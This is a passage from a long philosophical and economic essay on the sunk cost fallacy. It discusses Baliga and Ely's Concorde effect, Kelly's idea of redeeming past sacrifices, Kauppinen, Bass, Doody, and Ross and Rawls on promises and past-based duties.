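He should therefore expect the expensive book to earn 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. By the same calculation, the cheap book has a 50% chance of being good and expected earnings of 70. If each translation would cost 75 to finish, he should finish the expensive one and drop the cheap one.

He bought the book at that price when he could have refused, and that choice is evidence that the book is good. The price alone is not evidence, since good and weak books were equally common at both prices. The boat buyer can't make the same inference, because a coin toss set her price.

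A high price can also be a reason not to finish. Suppose authors who charge 50 also take 20 out of the later earnings, and the publisher's buying habits are the same. The expensive book is then worth 68 to him on average, slightly less than the cheap one.

### The forgetful investor

Baliga and Ely turn this idea into a general model. An investor learns the cost of starting a project, c₁, and forms an estimate X of the finished project's value. If she starts, she pays c₁ and later learns the cost of finishing, c₂. Finishing gives her X − c₁ − c₂ and stopping gives her −c₁, so if she remembers everything, she should finish whenever c₂ is no more than X.

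Now suppose she remembers c₁ but has forgotten X. Baliga and Ely think this is common, because spending leaves records and reasons often don't. A doctoral student may have no note of why he enrolled, but he knows that he has been at it for five years. The investor can then reason as follows:

1. At each starting cost, she would have started only projects worth at least some minimum, m.
2. So she should expect the forgotten project to be worth the average of all projects above that minimum, E(X | X ≥ m). She should finish if c₂ is no more than this average, which we can call k.
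3. The minimum is the value at which starting just breaks even: the chance that c₂ is at most k, times the average gain from finishing in those cases, equals c₁.
4. A higher starting cost raises the minimum, which raises the average, so she is willing to pay more to finish.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on each other, and more than one pair of m and k may satisfy both. Baliga and Ely prove that the best pair always moves upward as c₁ rises if starting costs are unrelated to value. They call the result the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding even though they knew it would be unprofitable. If two projects have the same value, the investor is more likely to finish the one that cost more to start. This looks like a fallacy, but she is making the best use of what she remembers.

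The prediction can reverse when a high starting cost is a sign of low value, perhaps because projects that are expensive to start are also expensive to run. The investor was still choosier about expensive projects, but she chose from a worse set. Baliga and Ely call this opposing influence the pro-rata effect. In their numerical example, the average value of the projects on offer is 1/c₁, where c₁ is the starting cost. When c₁ is small, a slight increase lowers this average sharply, so higher sunk costs make the investor less willing to finish. When c₁ is large, the average is already near zero and can't fall much further, so the Concorde effect is stronger.

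This defense fails the test because an investor who remembers X doesn't need c₁. The spending can also be someone else's, since a new executive who inherits a project can infer that her predecessor had good reasons for paying so much. Baliga and Ely suggest that Lou Gerstner had this kind of reason to continue his predecessor's restructuring when he took over IBM in 1993.

The same selection can look like a sunk cost effect in field studies. Even an investor with a perfect memory will finish a larger share of her expensive projects than of her cheap ones, because she started only the expensive projects that were good. A high price can similarly raise the rate of use among buyers by putting off people who wouldn't have used the product.

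### Testing the memory model

Baliga and Ely tested a simple version on 100 business students, 20 of whom they paid according to their results. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish, with every value equally likely and independent of the others. The students made all their starting decisions before returning to any project to finish it. When they returned, they saw two possible values and had to remember which was real. In some rounds the two values were the same, so they had nothing to remember.

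Nobody should pay 6 to start a project worth 7, since it can't do better than break even. A student who has paid 6 can therefore infer that the project is worth 12, and should finish it even for 10. One who has paid only 1 can't infer anything, and the average value of 9.5 doesn't justify paying 10. The students finished these shares of their projects when finishing cost 10:

| What the student saw | Had paid 1 | Had paid 6 |
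|---|---|---|
| The value was 12 | 90% | 58% |
| The value was 7 or 12 | 34% | 43% |

When the students knew the value was 12, finishing earned them 2, however much they had already paid. Many who had paid 6 gave up anyway, as if adding the 6 to the 10 they still had to pay and comparing the total with 12. The model doesn't predict this error. Baliga and Ely suggest that people have learned to treat a large past bill as a sign of overruns, and apply the habit even where it doesn't fit. That is possible, but a theory that allows for a habit of continuing after a large payment and a habit of quitting needs independent evidence about which one people have learned.

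When the students had to rely on memory, the difference went the other way, but it was only 9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Baliga and Ely's main estimate is much larger, at 41 points, because they assume that the habit of adding up costs was still lowering the completion rate by about 33 points. This assumption probably exaggerates the effect. Only 34% of students finished the cheap projects when they were unsure of the value, so a 33-point reduction by itself would have left almost nobody finishing the expensive ones.

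Among students who had always finished when they knew the value was 12, the gap was 18 percentage points (32% against 50%), which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. This gives the model some support, but even in this group, half the students who had paid 6 didn't draw the inference that would have earned them money.

### What failed attempts reveal

Past spending can be informative even to someone who remembers everything. Suppose exactly one key on a ring of ten opens a door. The first key has a 10% chance of working, but after eight failures the next has a 50% chance. Someone who would not have started with a 10% chance may be right to continue with a 50% chance.

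Repeated failure can also be a reason to stop. Suppose you win a prize for rolling a six, but there is an even chance that the die has no six on it. The first roll has about an 8% chance of winning. After ten failures, the next roll has only about a 2% chance, because the failures make it more likely that the die has no six. If you knew the die was fair, past rolls would not change your chance of winning on the next one.

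In a 2007 draft quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee and colleagues use this reasoning against the textbook rule. They argue that a firm's past spending can be irrelevant to a rational decision only if the chance of success from further spending is exactly constant. They consider this a rather special case and expect that success is usually closer after a larger investment.

The draft adds that a large loss can make it more valuable to keep a project open. Suppose a business will either gain or lose some amount next year, with equal chances, and its owner will find out which before she has to decide whether to continue. If the amount is 10, she can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 from waiting, because she will quit if the news is bad. If it is 50, she can expect 25. A large loss so far suggests that the results vary a lot, which makes waiting worth more. It may also suggest that the business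 is bad, so the owner has to weigh one inference against the other.

Limits on money and time give a different kind of reason to continue. A worker who would need three years to recover the cost of retraining may have a good reason to retrain at forty, but not two years before she retires. At that point, she keeps her old career because she has little time left, not because of what she has already put into it.

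All these reasons pass the test. Someone with a perfect memory and perfect self-control, alone in the building, should still take into account the keys she has tried. If a colleague had tried the same eight keys and told her, she would have the same reason to try the next one. Her choice is forward-looking because it doesn't depend on who tried the keys.

### Tickets bought in advance

In a passage quoted in Walton's *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* (2002), Nozick uses sunk costs differently, to get himself to go to more concerts. He knows that he often won't feel like leaving the house, so he buys tickets well ahead, although he could get them at the door. When the evening comes, he won't want to waste the money, so he will go more often than if he hadn't bought them in advance.

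Walton reports Steele's objection that buying a ticket in advance changes the later decision in an ordinary way, because the ticket holder no longer has to pay to get in. To test this objection, suppose a ticket costs 20. On a night when Nozick is slightly tired, the concert seems worth 10 more to him than staying home. He wouldn't pay 20 at the door, but he will go if he already has a ticket, even if he ignores sunk costs. On a night when he is exhausted, the concert seems worth 3 less than staying home. Free entry isn't enough to make him go that night, but a dislike of wasting the 20 might be.

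Steele is right about evenings when the ticket holder is only slightly tired. When the ticket holder is exhausted, Nozick's device of buying tickets in advance works only if that person tends to honor sunk costs, so it would not help a perfect economist, who ignores them. The theater experiment looked for this kind of tendency, but its results were inconclusive.

Walton has a similar example in which Mary buys a $2,000 treadmill because she thinks the expense will make her exercise. He notes that she may also exercise more because she no longer has to drive to a gym. He contrasts such cases with that of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. Ulysses had no decision left to make, whereas Nozick and Mary can still choose not to follow through.

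If Nozick had perfect self-control, he would go to the concert whenever his considered judgment favored it, and buying the ticket early would add nothing. Buying early also has a drawback, because a dislike of waste pushes him to go whether he is feeling lazy or has the flu, and so may get him to a concert that he would have advised himself to miss.

Walton goes further and treats the argument from sunk costs as a kind of argument from commitment, in which I should do something now because I committed myself to it earlier. But he allows people to withdraw their commitments, and most of the questions he wants them to ask are about the future, such as whether they have better alternatives and what the bad consequences might be. On his view, a doctoral student who despairs of her thesis but could finish it should perhaps carry on, while one who has lost interest in the subject should go to law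 school. Both have spent the same number of years, so the decision depends on their present goals.

### A reputation for persisting

People may also persist because of what others will think. Marginal Revolution gives the game-theoretic reason that someone who honors sunk costs can seem constant and reliable, and avoids looking wasteful. Others can then rely on her, much as they rely on someone who keeps promises, and rivals may decide not to challenge her.

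Walton takes an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, in which an electronics firm buys equipment partly to convince rivals that it is serious about a market. The purchase may deter rivals for two reasons. If the firm can't resell the equipment, staying in the market is cheap, so a rival should expect even a purely forward-looking firm to stay. If the firm is known for refusing to abandon its investments, a rival may keep out even when staying would lose the firm money. Only the second kind of deterrence requires a tendency to honor sunk costs, and it works only if the rival knows about that tendency.

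Baliga and Ely summarize a pricing experiment that comes close to removing the audience. In it, Theo Offerman and Jan Potters had firms pay to enter a market. Although the entry fee was sunk, firms with competitors raised their prices somewhat to reflect it, while monopolists didn't. This suggests that the competing firms weren't simply confused about costs. If each firm expects the others to include the fee in their prices, they can all keep prices high without an agreement.

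Reputation can also give the person who decides a reason to continue that the people who pay don't share. McAfee and colleagues count reputation among the rational reasons to persist, and a manager who cancels her own project may well look incompetent. Walton describes a senator who defended a public works program by arguing that stopping would waste the $1.1 billion already invested. Walton considers this an extreme case of the fallacy, but he observes that politicians who cancel such projects risk losing votes, so continuing may be rational for the senator even if it is a bad deal for the taxpayers.

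If nobody will ever know about the choice, none of these reasons apply. They probably explain only part of what people do, since participants in the effort experiments described earlier also persisted after working alone.

### A sign or a tool

A defender of the textbook rule can accept everything so far. She can say that the past cost is sometimes evidence about the future and sometimes a means of changing it, but that the reason to continue is always the future benefit. This reply is plainly right for the publisher and the woman with the keys, because the past cost would be irrelevant if they had the same information from another source.

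The rule that we should ignore sunk costs does not seem to be true by definition, even if every sensible response to a sunk cost turns out to be forward-looking. The worry that it is comes up in the comments on Callahan's *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs* (2013). One reader mentions a diner who forces himself to finish a spicy dish he hates, so that he will order more carefully in future. Another thinks that sunk costs can matter, but denies that the rule is a tautology. Under the rule, the diner would still be making a mistake if he finished the dish on his last visit to any restaurant, when he had no future orders to improve.

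The reply is less convincing when someone uses a sunk cost as a tool to motivate himself. Nozick's ticket gets him to the concert only if, when it is time to leave, he treats the wasted money as a reason to go. If he thought of the ticket merely as a trick to get himself to concerts, it would add nothing to his wish to hear the music, which wasn't enough to make him go. He therefore has a forward-looking reason to be someone who gives weight to sunk costs. Whether that makes it rational to give them weight on a particular evening is the problem McClennen faced with the resolute agent.

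### When a useful habit justifies the act

Sometimes a single act helps to maintain a habit. Nozick holds that when we adopt a principle, one action comes to stand for many others, which changes how much is at stake. (He also thinks an act can be valuable for what it symbolizes, which is a separate defense.) Suppose staying home tonight would give a concertgoer 3 more units of enjoyment than going, but would make him 5 percentage points more likely to skip each of 20 later concerts, each worth 5 units more to him than an evening at home. By staying home he would lose 20 × 0.05 × 5 = 5 units of expected future enjoyment, so he should go. If there were only one later concert, he would lose 0.25 units and should stay home. A firm that protects its reputation against future rivals can make the same calculation.

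A habit can also be justified because the agent can't tell when to make an exception. The economist Felix Höffler argues in a 2008 paper, discussed in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, that honoring sunk costs gives up some immediate gains in exchange for faster learning, since people learn little about projects they never complete. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* gives the example of a program that overestimates new projects and always switches to whatever looks best, so it never finishes anything. If the program could estimate its own bias, it could mark new projects down. If it can't, a general habit of finishing may be the best it can do, and following the habit is reasonable even in some cases where it turns out badly.

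At other times the agent knows that she is in an exceptional case but can't change how she or other people will react. The Prindle Institute argues that going to Yosemite despite the smoke may be the best choice, even if irrational dispositions make it so, because people can't always control their emotions or their families. The disappointment and quarrels that would follow from canceling are future consequences, so they count in the decision.

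In the remaining case, the agent knows that an exception would be better and could make one without any further effect. Suppose competitors have stayed away from a shopkeeper for years because they knew she would never abandon a shop she had put money into. In her last year before retirement, a competitor opens next door anyway, and she would do better to close early. She has no later rivals to deter, and staying open won't affect the years when competitors stayed away. She can be glad of the disposition that protected her and still have no forward-looking reason to act on it now. McClennen's defense of resolute choice is no stronger here than it was for the gambler.

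## When the past matters for its own sake

The shopkeeper in her last year before retirement has no forward-looking reason to keep a losing shop open. Some philosophers think a person in her position can have another kind of reason, because what she does next affects what her past efforts amounted to. The past would then matter even to someone who knew exactly how each option would turn out.

The earlier formula for sunk costs had a term w for how much an agent cares about not wasting what went before, which economists set at zero. Anyone who defends a larger w should be able to explain where it comes from and how large it can get. Three cases help to test the answers:

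- A hermit has spent ten years cutting steps up to a lookout on his mountain. He could finish them in a month, but he would get slightly more out of a month's fishing. Nobody else will ever see the steps or hear about them.
- A woman who grew up in a cult made it her life's work to fill a lake with trash, and she is halfway there. A full lake would be no use to anyone.
- A government has lost 10,000 soldiers in a war. Its leaders say that if they stop now, those soldiers will have died in vain.

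### Redeeming other people's sacrifices

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose remark about redeeming past efforts came up earlier, set out his defense in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). To set aside cases in which past costs only help to predict the future, Kelly imagines an agent who can foresee everything that will follow from each of her options. As *sunk cost fallacy* (2020) explains his argument, she may still need to know about the past:

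1. It can be reasonable to prefer that other people's sacrifices help to achieve something valuable, instead of coming to nothing.
2. An agent can sometimes ensure this by finishing a valuable project that others worked on and can't complete themselves. Kelly calls this redeeming their efforts.
3. Foresight alone doesn't tell her which of her options would redeem anything. For that, she has to know who gave up what, and for what purpose.
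4. So the past can bear on her choice even when she doesn't need it to predict anything.

Suppose several volunteers died digging a well for a charity. The charity can either finish that well, which will serve 95 households, or dig a new one that will serve 100. A director who cares about redeeming the volunteers' deaths may choose the old well, although she knows the new one would do slightly more good.

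The argument depends mostly on its first step. Kelly claims that no preference is irrational in itself, and that even if some are, it is unclear why a preference for redemption would be. That defense is too permissive, since it would apply equally to the buyer who finishes boats only on Tuesdays. His other suggestion, that people redeem past efforts out of respect for those who made them, is more promising because it gives a reason for the preference.

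But respect for past efforts can't extend to every expense. Brian Weatherson (2004), in a blog post also called *Sunk Costs*, recalls that the Boston Red Sox kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Weatherson doesn't think the team should have tried to redeem its decision to acquire him, and he asks for a fuller theory of which past acts deserve to be redeemed. He notices that Kelly often calls such acts "sacrifices", which may be part of the answer, since the volunteers gave up their lives for other people, while the Red Sox made a bad purchase.

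### Is this still the sunk cost fallacy?

A critic could accept all this but argue that the director acts out of respect for the dead volunteers and so isn't honoring a sunk cost. Doody illustrates this objection with opera tickets that explode if nobody uses them. Anyone who had bought one would have an excellent reason to go to the opera, but that wouldn't show that sunk costs matter.

Kelly replies with a dilemma. On a wide definition, people honor sunk costs whenever they are more inclined to continue a project because they have invested in it. Redemption then counts as honoring sunk costs, so honoring them isn't always irrational. A narrow definition excludes anyone who has an independent preference for finishing what has been started. This rules out redemption, but it also rules out some standard examples of the fallacy. People who wanted the United States to stay in Vietnam because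 of the lives already lost had such a preference, so on this definition they didn't commit the fallacy.

The dilemma works against the claim that people often honor sunk costs and are always irrational to do so. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that honoring sunk costs, widely defined, is usually a mistake, which Kelly doesn't need to deny. But a critic who retreats to this second claim has to explain what is wrong with the preference in each case, because pointing out that the cost is in the past is no longer enough.

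Kelly sets aside people who continue only to avoid regret, since their reason for continuing concerns the future. But as *sunk cost fallacy* points out, they would feel no regret if they gave no weight to the money they had already spent.

### The story of a life

Kelly's examples concern what other people gave up, but many people care in the same way about their own past. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argues that how well a life goes depends on how its parts are related as well as how good each one is. He compares two people who each have ten bad years of marriage followed by lasting happiness. One divorces and is happy with someone new. The other saves the marriage, and the bad years help make the later ones happy. Velleman thinks the second life is better, even if both people are equally happy at every moment, because its bad years weren't simply a loss.

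This kind of concern affects a choice in an example from Elizabeth Anderson, quoted by a reader of Callahan's post on sunk costs. A couple have spent their lives building up a family restaurant, and a big chain offers to buy it. They refuse because selling would turn their life stories into those of successful sell-outs. Anderson expects consequentialists to accuse them of irrationally counting sunk costs. But the couple care about what their years of work were for, and don't think that refusing will recover those years.

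These examples leave open why past effort is worth redeeming. In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore distinguishes the view that achieving a goal is good for a person in itself from the view that the value of achieving it can depend on other things, such as what she sacrificed for it. On the second view, the couple might have less reason to keep the restaurant if running it had always been easy and pleasant.

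Nozick's idea of symbolic utility would also support the couple in keeping the restaurant. An act can stand for something the agent values, and Nozick thinks some of that value belongs to the act itself. Keeping the restaurant might stand for loyalty to the family. He adds symbolic utility, with its own weight, to the utility the agent expects from an act's results. The idea fits many cases in which people honor the past, but it doesn't limit what an act can stand for or how much weight the symbol should have, so it could also support finishing a ruinous project because doing so symbolized determination.

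### When an investment is not yet sunk

In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen (2020) agrees with economists that it is irrational to care about sunk costs, but he thinks they count too many costs as sunk. In his view, a past investment is sunk if and only if nothing the agent can do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for her.

Suppose you paid $120 to see a band, and someone gives you a ticket to see a better one on the same night. Using the first ticket wouldn't make buying it a noticeably better investment, so the $120 is sunk and you should go to the better concert. Now suppose Jerry, a lawyer who nearly ruined his life with drink and drugs in his twenties, can work for a charity that helps immigrants or for one that helps young people, many of whom have problems with addiction. He would be equally happy and do equally good work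 at either. But if he works with the young people, he can use what he learned from his bad years, which then contribute to something worthwhile. Kauppinen thinks that, unlike the money spent on the ticket, this gives Jerry a reason of self-interest to choose that job, even if a pill would make him forget his past.

Two principles explain the difference. First, an action is good for a person to the extent that it helps her reach her aims, especially worthwhile ones, so what she does later can make her earlier actions better for her. Second, success and failure matter more when a person has earned them. Kauppinen imagines two people who each find a complete dinosaur skeleton in Peru. Ellie plans the expedition, raises the money and digs for two weeks. Florence falls asleep outside a bar, and a stray dog brings her the bones. Finding the skeleton does more for Ellie's life than for Florence's,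 and failing would have been worse for Ellie. Buying a concert ticket takes almost no effort, so it matters little whether you use it.

Kauppinen gives the past more weight than most of these writers do. He argues that because a person is the same person throughout her life, she should care as much about the success of her past actions as about that of her present or future ones. In practice, past actions rarely take priority, because we can usually do much less to make them succeed. He also thinks that if a past aim and a present one are equally worthwhile, we should normally pursue the present one, since plans are useless if we keep treating them as open.

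Kauppinen's definition doesn't settle much by itself, because what counts as sunk depends on what is good for a person. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, would say that Jerry's bad years are entirely sunk because no later choice can improve them. Kauppinen's examples make his view of the good attractive, but a hedonist can reject that view without being confused about sunk costs.

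### Promises and an unfinished symphony

Bass argues that the usual argument against honoring sunk costs would also rule out practices that nobody objects to. Suppose a couple have paid a $100 deposit for a weekend at a resort, and halfway there they realize they would rather be at home. On the standard theory they should turn back, just like a couple with the same money, preferences and prospects who had paid no deposit.

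The same comparison applies to promises. You have promised to take in a neighbor's mail, but then you fall ill. The trouble of fetching the mail now exactly balances the neighbor's likely annoyance if you don't. Someone in the same position who had made no promise would have no reason to prefer either option, so on the standard theory you have none either. Bass finds this hard to believe. One could reply that by breaking the promise you would lose your status as a promise-keeper, but the couple could equally say that by turning back they would lose their status as people who honor sunk costs.

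Bass concludes that the standard theory is incomplete. The comparison with promises shows that if we dismiss sunk costs merely because two people face the same future, we must dismiss promises too. But it doesn't show that sunk costs matter. Someone who was promised something may have a claim to have the promise kept, and nobody has such a claim on the couple's deposit.

Bass's own proposal concerns projects whose parts are worth more together than separately. Suppose a composer has written part of a symphony. Whether she finishes it determines whether what she wrote six weeks ago was the opening of a symphony or of a fragment. Bass thinks this can properly affect her decision when her other reasons are nearly balanced. He sees the same pattern in friendships, marriages and careers. He adds that someone who is always ready to leave for a better friend or a better career is likely to end up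 without a good one, though that is a forward-looking reason to stay.

### A flattering story

Doody starts from what people want others to believe about their past. You suffer what he calls diachronic misfortune if your decisions lead to an outcome you consider worse than one you could have had by deciding differently earlier. Bad luck can cause this even if you are perfectly rational.

Suppose you paid $100 for an opera ticket and now don't feel like going. If you stay home, it is obvious that you would have been better off not buying the ticket. If you go, people can believe that everything went as you wanted. Doody thinks this explains why we feel pressure to go. It also explains why nobody wears a rented raincoat on a sunny day to get their money's worth, since wearing it would only draw attention to the mistake. He cites some evidence, which he admits is scant, that the sunk cost effect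 shrinks when everyone can see that continuing would be worse than never having started.

Doody thinks we want a good story about ourselves for its own sake, though the desire began with reputation. People who looked reliable found partners more easily, so we came to want such a story even when it brings no benefit. He compares this to our taste for sweetness, which we have because sugar helped our ancestors survive, though it isn't unreasonable to enjoy an artificial sweetener. He gives the desire only as much weight as any other, so a bad cold is enough to outweigh it.

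However, an explanation of how we acquired a desire doesn't show whether we should act on it. Evolution may also have given us a taste for revenge. And someone who enjoys a sweetener gets the sweetness she wants, but going to the opera to hide a mistake doesn't undo it.

### The hermit

Kelly's argument gives the hermit no reason to finish his steps, because it concerns other people's efforts. It would apply if an earlier hermit had begun the steps. Neither Kauppinen nor Bass requires an audience, and both can support finishing because the steps are a modest but worthwhile project, the hermit has worked hard on them, and fishing would be only slightly better.

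Doody allows the hermit to be his own audience, and cites evidence that people care about how they present themselves even in private. But the hermit knows he would rather fish. To get the story he wants, he would have to deceive himself, and Doody admits that this is very hard to do deliberately. Doody's account therefore applies less well to the hermit the better he understands his own motives.

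On Kauppinen's and Bass's views, ten years of work give the hermit an extra reason to finish the steps, which a newcomer who found identical half-cut steps would lack. A critic might object that the hermit is only looking ahead, since whether he finishes is a fact about the future, but the newcomer could bring about the same future by finishing the steps he found.

The hermit can't change what happened, but later events can affect what earlier ones amounted to, as the Prindle Institute also argues. Kauppinen borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618, even a chronicler who knew everything happening then couldn't have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because that depended on what came later.

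### The lake

In Kauppinen's example of the woman from the cult, he thinks she should stop filling the lake if she has something better to do, because her aim is worthless and so her past efforts have nothing to contribute to. In his reverse case, an engineer on the verge of a breakthrough in solar cells joins the cult and starts filling the lake. Kauppinen thinks it would be better for her to finish the solar cells, although she no longer wants to, provided that the other drawbacks aren't too great. On Kelly's and Bass's views, the woman in the first case would also have no reason to continue, since a full lake has no value that could redeem her work or make its parts worth more.

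Doody's account is less reassuring because it implies that the woman has some reason, however weak, to keep dumping trash if she still lives among people who admire the project. Finishing it would let her pass for someone whose life has gone to plan. Symbolic utility could also give her a reason if the lake stands for devotion.

She may be able to redeem those years another way, by helping others leave the cult. Marginal Revolution cites Gilbert Harman's observation that people often adopt new ends so that their past efforts will have been useful. Kauppinen approves of this, since Jerry didn't drink in order to become a better counselor. But people who are good at inventing such ends could persuade themselves that almost anything was worth doing, so the new end should be worthwhile apart from its effect on the past.

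### The war

Redemption is most dangerous when it costs lives. Suppose victory would be worth 600 lives in itself, and one more campaign would cost 1,000 lives and have a 50% chance of winning the war. Looking only ahead, the government should stop, because 0.5 × 600 − 1,000 = −700. Now suppose that victory would also redeem every soldier who had died, including those in the new campaign, and that each redemption is worth a fifth of a life. The campaign is then worth

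0.5 × (600 + 0.2 × 11,000) − 1,000 = 400,

so the government fights on. If it loses, it has 11,000 dead to redeem, and the next campaign is worth 500. Each defeat strengthens the case for another attempt, unless it also lowers the chance of victory. Giving each redemption less weight only delays the problem. At a tenth of a life, the government would stop after 10,000 deaths but fight on after 14,000.

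Kelly can answer that someone who argues this way puts too much weight on redeeming the dead compared with saving the living, which is a different mistake from honoring sunk costs. That protects his argument, because he claims only that redemption can sometimes be a good reason. But the government needs to know how much weight to give redemption, and his answer leaves that open.

Bass's restriction to nearly balanced choices would stop the war, since a difference of 700 lives is not a near tie. A limit on the total value of redemption would also stop it. If redeeming all the dead could never be worth more than 500 lives, the campaign would be worth at most 0.5 × 1,100 − 1,000 = −450, however many had died. Kauppinen's account is about self-interest and doesn't cover how a government should weigh other people's lives. Doody's account gives the leaders a motive to hide that they lost a bet,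 but that motive doesn't justify more deaths.

Kelly's appeal to respect suggests why there should be a limit. If we owe it to dead soldiers to care what became of their efforts, we owe at least as much to the soldiers who would die next, and they can still be saved. Respect for the dead might justify choosing the well that serves 95 households over the one that serves 100, but it can't justify sending 1,000 people to their deaths for a victory that isn't worth their lives.

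## Promises, desert and gratitude

A government that mourns its soldiers may feel that it owes them something. People also owe each other things for more ordinary reasons, many of which lie in the past. Suppose a woman has $1,000 to give away, and it would do as much good for Ana as for Ben. If she promised it to Ana last year, Ana should get it. Ana also has the better case if she once nursed the woman through an illness, or if the money is a prize and Ana did the best work. If any of these things were true of Ben instead, he should get the money.

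To keep the futures the same, suppose Ana and Ben have forgotten all this and nobody will ever find out. The money will do the same good whichever of them gets it, so if the woman decides based on the past, her choice is path dependent. Most people would think worse of her if she ignored the past.

### Duties that rest on the past

The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, traces several of our duties to past events:

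- Fidelity: we should keep our promises, including implicit ones, such as the undertaking not to lie that we give by entering a conversation.
- Reparation: we should make up for the wrongs we have done.
- Gratitude: we should return the services that others have done for us.
- Justice: we should try to bring people's happiness into line with their merit.

He calls these prima facie duties. Each would settle what we ought to do if no other moral consideration counted against it. Some other duties on his list, such as helping people and not harming them, don't depend on any particular past event.

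Desert doesn't always depend on the past. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that anyone who deserves something deserves it because of some fact about her, which is the basis of her desert. That fact may be a past deed, such as winning a race. It may also be her present character, as in Ross's example of merit, which compares a very good person with a very bad one. A state utility could favor giving more to good people without depending on their past. To find out whether someone thinks that deeds matter in themselves, we could ask him about two equally brave women, only one of whom ever had the chance to rescue anybody. If he thinks only the rescuer deserves a medal, he is treating her deed as the basis.

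Ross tests these duties against the view that we should always do whatever produces the most good. Suppose keeping a promise to A would give him 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, to whom you promised nothing. Ross thinks only a much bigger difference would justify breaking the promise. He thinks the same if the 1,001 units would go to A himself, through some benefit other than the promised one, so the duty isn't just a way of favoring A. Like Kelly, Ross leaves open how much the past should count, and he has no formula for how big the difference must be. We have to weigh the duties in each case, and he compares the result to a judgment about the beauty of a poem.

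### A promise nobody else knows about

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do, can reply that breaking a promise also damages trust. Suppose keeping the promise to A strengthens trust by 30 units and breaking it weakens trust by 20. Keeping it is then worth 1,000 + 30 = 1,030, and breaking it is worth 1,001 − 20 = 981. Ross answers that this only raises the amount B must gain before the utilitarian recommends breaking the promise. If B would gain 1,051, breaking it is worth 1,051 − 20 = 1,031, and the utilitarian has to recommend it for one extra unit of good.

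In some cases, breaking a promise wouldn't damage trust. Ross imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the philosopher John Rawls (1955) prefers a more realistic case, in which a son makes his dying father a promise about the estate. Suppose he promised to give the house to a family friend, and nobody else heard. After the funeral, he learns that a hospital could do slightly more good with it. The friend expects nothing, and the father can no longer feel let down.

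The son has very few forward-looking reasons to keep his word. His reputation is safe, since nobody will know. He might feel guilty, but presumably only because he thinks he owed his father something, so the guilt can't be what makes the promise binding. Breaking this promise might make it easier for him to break others. That is a real reason to keep it, though probably a weak one, and Ross's dying man doesn't have it. If the son should still give the friend the house, he has a reason that he wouldn't have if he had inherited the house without promising anything.

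Philosophers disagree about what this reason is. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, reports that many appeal to a duty to follow the rules of a useful or fair social practice, while others see a broken promise as a direct wrong to the person whose expectations it disappoints. The second view has trouble with the father's case, because he died still expecting his son to keep the promise. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, assumes that we can create an obligation just by communicating that we are undertaking one. On that view, the son's obligation began when he spoke and doesn't depend on what his father can still feel. But someone who doubts that such a promise is binding will also doubt that we can create obligations this way.

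### Whose cost, and whose claim?

Unlike the sunk costs that Bass compared it to, a promise gives another person a claim. The father could have released his son from the promise, whereas the couple who paid a deposit for a weekend at a resort can turn back without anyone releasing them. A promise also doesn't get its force from what the promiser gave up to make it, since most promises require giving up nothing. With gratitude, it was the other person who gave something up.

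It seems artificial to say that the couple owe it to their earlier selves to use the deposit, as if last month's selves had a claim on them. Ross raises a similar problem when he considers "claim" as a name for prima facie duties. He notes that the word suggests two people, and he thinks it would be artificial to say that one's own character has a claim on one.

It is harder to say what we owe people for sacrifices that did no good. In *Reciprocity, Inequality, and Unsuccessful Rescues*, Eskens discusses people who end up in danger after trying and failing to save someone else. If we can't save both, Eskens thinks we sometimes may, and sometimes should, give the failed rescuer the better chance of being saved. The attempt itself seems to count in the rescuer's favor. Gratitude in Ross's sense doesn't cover this, because it repays services done to oneself, and the person choosing may have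 received nothing from the rescuer.

But the rescuer's claim is to receive help herself. The volunteers who died digging a well may have similar claims. Their families can ask for support, and perhaps we owe it to the dead to remember them, whether or not anyone finishes the well. The volunteers would have a claim to have the well finished if, for example, the charity had assured them that it would finish it, and the charity would then be keeping a promise. So the distinction between a claim and an expense mostly holds. Without such an assurance, redeeming the volunteers' efforts may still be a way of respecting them, but nobody can demand it.

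### A good practice and a single act

Rawls shows how someone who thinks that "bygones are bygones" can still want people to base decisions on the past. He separates the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act within it. If a boy asks his father why J is in jail, the father can answer that J robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail, the father will talk about keeping everyone safe. The judge considers what J did when applying a law that the legislator chose for its future effects.

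A forward-looking legislator also has good reason not to let judges decide cases by their future consequences. Rawls imagines an institution called "telishment", under which officials may frame an innocent person when they think it would stop a wave of crime. Nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty, everyone would worry about being next, and it would be hard to stop officials from abusing their power. Telishment would also deter crime poorly, just as prices would guide buyers poorly if they changed at random and buyers learned them only after agreeing to buy.

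Promising works similarly. We make promises so that people can plan around what we will do, and they couldn't if we kept the right to do whatever turned out best. The practice may excuse breaking a promise when keeping it would be disastrous, but not merely because breaking it would be a little better overall. Rawls says we would wonder whether a person who offered that excuse knew what "I promise" means. The son can't defend himself by pointing to the hospital, just as a chess player can't justify a move by arguing about what would make chess a better game.

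This explains why a forward-looking person would want there to be promises that bind people in this way. But the son may understand the practice and still ask why he should follow it now, when nobody will know. If the answer is only that the practice does good, he faces McClennen's problem of getting from a good way of choosing to a good act. Rawls replies that the practice doesn't allow him this choice. That describes the practice correctly, but it doesn't explain why he should follow it.

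Utilitarians also face a difficulty about which promises to make. In *A plethora of promises*, Cholbi (2013) claims that, on the most plausible utilitarian account, promises do good by assuring people that we will do what was desirable anyway. Cholbi argues that this account would require us to make a promise whenever keeping it would maximize well-being. Most of us, however, think we are usually free not to promise.

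### Counting a broken promise as a bad result

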